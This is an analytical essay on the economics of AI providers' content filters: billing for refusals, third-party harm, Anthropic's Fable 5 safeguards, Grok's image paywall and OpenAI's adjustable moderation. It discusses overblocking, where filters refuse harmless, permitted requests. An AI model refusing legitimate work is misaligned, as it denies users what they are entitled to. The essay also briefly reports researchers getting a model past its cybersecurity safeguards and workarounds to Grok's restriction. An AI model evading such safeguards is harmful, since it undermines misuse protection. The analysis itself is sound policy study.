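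Charging for blocked requests weakens a provider's incentive to avoid blocking harmless ones. When a provider avoids such a mistake, it gains the margin on the answer (m) and keeps the user's goodwill (k), but loses the income from the block (b). Each avoided mistake is therefore worth m + k − b. In the illustrative cases, that is 7 cents if blocks are free and 2 cents if a block earns 5 cents.

The earlier filter wrongly blocked 9,990 of a million requests. Halving those errors would be worth about $350 to the provider if blocks are free, but about $100 if blocks are charged. If customers resented the charge enough to raise k to $0.15, halving them would be worth about $600. A provider whose customers don't notice the charge therefore has the least reason to improve its filter.

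Anthropic's policy of charging only in categories with few false positives could counteract this. Under that policy, it would have to stop billing in biology if false positives became common there, and could start billing in cybersecurity if they became rare, which would reward accuracy. But Anthropic measures the false positives itself and hasn't published a cut-off for what counts as few.

In related work, Liu and colleagues find that a platform with imperfect technology may remove more moderate content than extreme content. They conclude that nobody can tell how extreme a platform is just from what it removes. Similarly, it is hard to judge a provider's motives from a high refusal rate, which may reflect a poor classifier as much as a cautious provider.

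### When other people bear the harm

H covers only the provider's own loss. If a harmful answer costs the provider $10 and everyone else $90, the full loss is $100. Using the full loss in the formula with free blocks lowers the threshold from 0.70% to 0.07%. The provider would answer requests with a risk between those two figures, although answering them does more harm than good on average.

A charge could partly correct this. At $0.05 per block, the provider's own best threshold falls to 0.20%, which is closer to 0.07%. But this assumes that honest users lose no more from a refusal than the provider does. If a mistaken refusal costs an honest user and the provider $1 in total, the best threshold for everyone combined is

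($0.02 + $1) / ($100 + $1) = 1.01%

The provider would then block too much even if blocked requests were free, and charging for them would make the overblocking worse. The charge doesn't appear in this calculation because the customer loses what the provider gains.

The share of the harm that falls on people outside the provider varies by subject. Misuse in biology could harm anyone. Two of Anthropic's billed categories, frontier AI development and reasoning extraction, cover requests that could help its competitors, so Anthropic would bear much of the loss. Anthropic argues that distillation also endangers the public, because competitors could release the copied abilities without safeguards.

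In an October filing, Anthropic told prospective investors that safety incidents could lead to regulation and damage its reputation and business, according to *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026). The filing also discusses a serious incident involving another company's AI. If one company's mistake makes customers and governments lose trust in every provider, that company bears only part of the harm.

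The law may also make a company count harm to others. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes the company as a public benefit corporation, which must balance its stockholders' financial interests with the interests of people materially affected by its conduct and with its stated public purpose. This duty gives such a company a formal reason to use a larger H, but leaves its directors a lot of room to decide how large H should be.

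### Fable 5's filters

Anthropic used its broadest filters when it earned least from blocking. When Fable 5 launched in June, early refusals on the API were free. The fallback model, Opus 4.8, cost half as much as Fable 5, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). A blocked request therefore brought in half the usual revenue if the customer used the fallback and nothing otherwise, so income from refusals can't explain why the launch filters were so strict.

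Anthropic wrote in its launch announcement that it wanted to release Fable safely as soon as it could, "even at the cost of overly broad safeguards". In August it said that waiting for a better biology filter would have delayed the release by weeks or months.

A strict filter can therefore increase revenue even if the provider earns nothing from blocked requests. For example, a model might receive a million requests a day and earn a margin of $0.02 on each one it answers, while its filter blocks 5% of them and loses $0.05 in goodwill per block. The provider would make $19,000 a day from answered requests and lose $2,500 in goodwill, so releasing the model early would be worth $16,500 a day. The formula for a single request leaves out this gain because it applies only to a model that has already been released.

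Anthropic also had a safety reason for a broad filter. Its tests suggested that Fable 5 could significantly help someone develop a biological weapon, and it cited a US intelligence assessment that several governments probably have active chemical and biological weapons programmes. A large H and a wish to launch quickly both lead to a broad filter, so we can't tell from the launch which mattered more.

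The effect of government pressure is easier to see. On June 12, the US government imposed export controls on Fable 5 after learning that Amazon researchers had got it to identify software vulnerabilities. The order barred foreign nationals from using the model, and Anthropic couldn't immediately check users' nationality, so it suspended access for everyone. It restored access on July 1 with a new cybersecurity classifier that blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time. Anthropic warned that the classifier would also flag harmless requests more often during routine coding.

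According to Anthropic, much weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities, so the bypass did little direct harm. But the provider's loss was large. For the imaginary model worth $16,500 a day, a 19-day suspension would cost $313,500, about the same as 4.5 million mistaken blocks at 7 cents each. A provider that has been through a suspension has good reason to block requests it considers harmless if they might alarm a regulator.

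In August, Anthropic cut biology fallbacks by about 85%. This increased its revenue, because customers whose requests would have gone to Opus 5 now paid Fable's higher price. At the prices of the time, a 500-token prompt and a 1,000-token answer cost 5.5 cents on Fable 5 and 2.75 cents on Opus 5, so preventing 850 of every 1,000 fallbacks would have added about $23 in revenue. If Anthropic had billed for refusals, the gain would have been about $19. For short prompts, then, the charge would have only slightly reduced the incentive to narrow the filter.

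A better classifier is at least as good an explanation. Experts inside and outside Anthropic advised on the rewritten rules, which listed harmless uses in detail. The company then checked that the retrained classifier still generally blocked harmful and dual-use requests.

A more accurate classifier could block fewer harmless requests and still catch just as many dangerous ones, whereas raising the threshold alone would let more of both through. Anthropic may have done both, since its diagram of the change shows the boundary moving towards riskier requests and, according to the caption, the classifier also became better at telling harmless requests from dual-use ones. Outsiders can't separate the two effects because Anthropic didn't publish how many dangerous requests each version missed.

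Customers had some influence. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reported in September that Anthropic was trying to relax some safeguards after customers raised concerns about how often Fable refused. Anthropic presented the changes in Fable 5.1 as a response to customer feedback on price, data retention and safeguards. In terms of the formula, Anthropic had learned that k was larger than it wanted.

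The report also points out that both Anthropic and OpenAI were preparing to sell shares to the public. The two companies nevertheless moved in different directions on filtering. On the day Anthropic released Fable 5.1 with looser filters, OpenAI announced that its Astra model had reached a "critical" level of cybersecurity ability. OpenAI limited the most powerful features to trusted testers and warned that its safeguards might mistakenly slow or stop legitimate work. This contrast doesn't rule out that Anthropic loosened its filters to please investors, because the difference could come from the models, since a more dangerous one means a larger H.

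It isn't clear that refusals lose Anthropic much business. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts the company's third-quarter revenue at $16.8 billion, up 45% from the previous quarter but a slowdown by its standards. The explanations it gives include Fable's data-retention rules, dislike of several Opus models, strong competition from Astra and possibly the season, but not refusals.

Based on that revenue figure, Anthropic could probably earn little from blocks. If one request in 1,000 were a billed refusal, and each were billed at 25% of the price of an average request, refusals would have brought in about $4.2 million over a full quarter, or 0.025% of revenue. If the charge drove away customers who account for the same share of revenue, Anthropic would lose as much as it gained.

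Cybersecurity is the best evidence that other factors matter more than billing. Early refusals in that category have been free since June. Anthropic made the filter stricter in July under government pressure, then more lenient in September, when it began to let Fable look for vulnerabilities. It earned nothing from these refusals throughout, so income from them can't have caused either change. In biology, Anthropic narrowed the filter before it resumed billing, which is consistent with its explanation that it charges where mistakes have become rare.

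Billing could still affect filtering. Anthropic has charged for biology refusals only since September 24, and an incentive might take longer than that to influence how a company maintains a filter. Based on the formula, any effect would be most likely in long conversations with fallback, where a provider can earn more from a block than from an answer.

### Grok's paywall

On January 9, 2026, Grok began telling users on X that only paying subscribers could generate or edit images. xAI, which then made Grok, introduced this restriction in response to a scandal over Grok's image tool. According to *Lawmakers and victims criticize the choice to limit Grok’s AI image generation* (Nolan, 2026), the tool had been producing thousands of sexualised images an hour of people who hadn't consented, including children.

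The restriction applied to every free user, whatever they asked for, so it wasn't a filter in the usual sense, but the formula still helps show why it might be profitable. If each image costs the provider 3 cents to make, refusing a free user costs 5 cents in goodwill, and H is $10, the best threshold for free users is 0.20%. If refusing a subscriber costs 20 cents, because they may cancel, the best threshold for subscribers is 1.7%. The provider would then accept about eight times as much risk from a subscriber as from a free user.

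A paywall can also lead refused users to subscribe. If one in 500 refused users buys a subscription worth $50 in profit, each refusal earns an average of 10 cents. With the other values unchanged, the provider would make more money by refusing every free user than by serving any of them. These figures are also illustrative, but they show how an unpopular restriction could be profitable.

404 Media's *Masterful Gambit* interpreted the change as an attempt to push more people to subscribe. The message invited users to subscribe to unlock the feature, which shows that the company was willing to make money from the restriction, but not that money was the reason for it.

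UK ministers had warned that X could face heavy fines or be blocked, according to eWeek's *Grok Restricts Image Generation After Backlash Over Explicit AI Imagery*. A day before the change, the European Commission ordered X to keep documents related to Grok until the end of 2026 (Tech Brew, 2026). The victims bore almost all of the direct harm, and many of them probably had no commercial relationship with X. Legal threats like these make a provider count harm to such people as its own loss.

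Requiring payment may also improve safety, because users who know that the company can identify them may be less willing to make illegal images. *X limits Grok image editing, generation to paying users* (Figueiredo, 2026) reports that only people who had given X full account and payment details could still use Grok's image tools. This requirement resembles the identity checks that Anthropic and OpenAI use for trusted access, though a payment card is much weaker proof of identity than a government-issued ID.

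The details fit neither explanation well. TechSpot reported that people who didn't pay could still generate images in the separate Grok app. A company that mainly wanted to sell subscriptions or to prevent abuse would have had reason to close the app to them too. TechSpot suggested that X wanted to get the controversial pictures out of its public feed quickly. That would fit a concern for reputation, because the app didn't publish the images it made.

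Explicit deepfakes on X reportedly fell noticeably after the change. But Tech Brew called the restriction half-hearted at best, citing simple workarounds found by The Verge. Lawmakers and victims told Nolan it was "insulting" and "not effective". A filter that blocked sexualised pictures of real people would have addressed the harm more directly, but it would also have applied to subscribers, the customers X most needed to keep.

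### A filter that customers can adjust

OpenAI lets developers choose how strict the filter is for image requests. It introduced its image model gpt-image-1 on the API with a moderation setting that has two values. The default, "auto", applies standard filtering, and "low" is less restrictive. OpenAI shut that model down in October 2026 but kept the setting for its newer image models.

A single threshold is a poor fit when mistaken blocks hurt some customers more than others. A studio that makes horror posters may lose a client if the filter rejects a finished design, while a company that makes greetings cards may hardly notice. If a mistaken block costs the provider $0.20 in goodwill with the studio and $0.05 with the card company, its best thresholds with free blocks are 2.2% for the studio and 0.70% for the card company. Offering a choice of settings lets OpenAI get closer to both without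 having to find out what each customer needs.

But people with bad intentions can choose "low" too. If 0.5% of requests at "low" were harmful, compared with 0.1% at the default, a threshold of 2.2% would be about four times the average risk at "low", while the default threshold of 0.70% would be seven times the average there. OpenAI would therefore have to block requests at "low" that stood out less from the rest, which would reduce the benefit to honest developers. A provider can limit this by keeping its most important rules the same at both settings.

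Competition may also have encouraged OpenAI to loosen its rules for images. The Decoder reported on an earlier loosening in ChatGPT, which OpenAI's Joanne Jang presented as a change in how the company's thinking had evolved. The article suggested that more permissive rivals, especially Grok 3, and political pressure against content moderation probably played a part. A permissive rival makes a mistaken refusal more damaging to a provider, because the customer can get the same picture elsewhere. It could also make leniency riskier if a scandal at the rival led to regulation of the whole industry, as happened to some extent with Grok.

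Revenue from blocked requests is a weak explanation for OpenAI's setting. If the forum user who tested image billing was right, OpenAI charges for images it blocks after generation. It would then lose some of that income by loosening the filter, although customers who get usable images may buy more of them. Better classifiers could also explain the setting, since a company that can reliably recognise the worst images has less need to block suggestive ones.

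Every image uses OpenAI's computing time, so the formula predicts stricter filtering in ChatGPT, where many users pay a flat fee, than on the API, where OpenAI sells images individually. One report contradicts this. In *API Issue*, the developer of the goth-themed aerobics pictures complained that ChatGPT accepted the prompt the API had blocked, even though the API's filter was set to "low".

A single developer's experience is weak evidence, and OpenAI may have good reasons to be stricter on the API. It can see how a ChatGPT user behaves over time, but an API request may come from a stranger using somebody else's app. Harmful API requests are therefore harder to trace and bans are less effective, which raises the expected loss from answering those requests.
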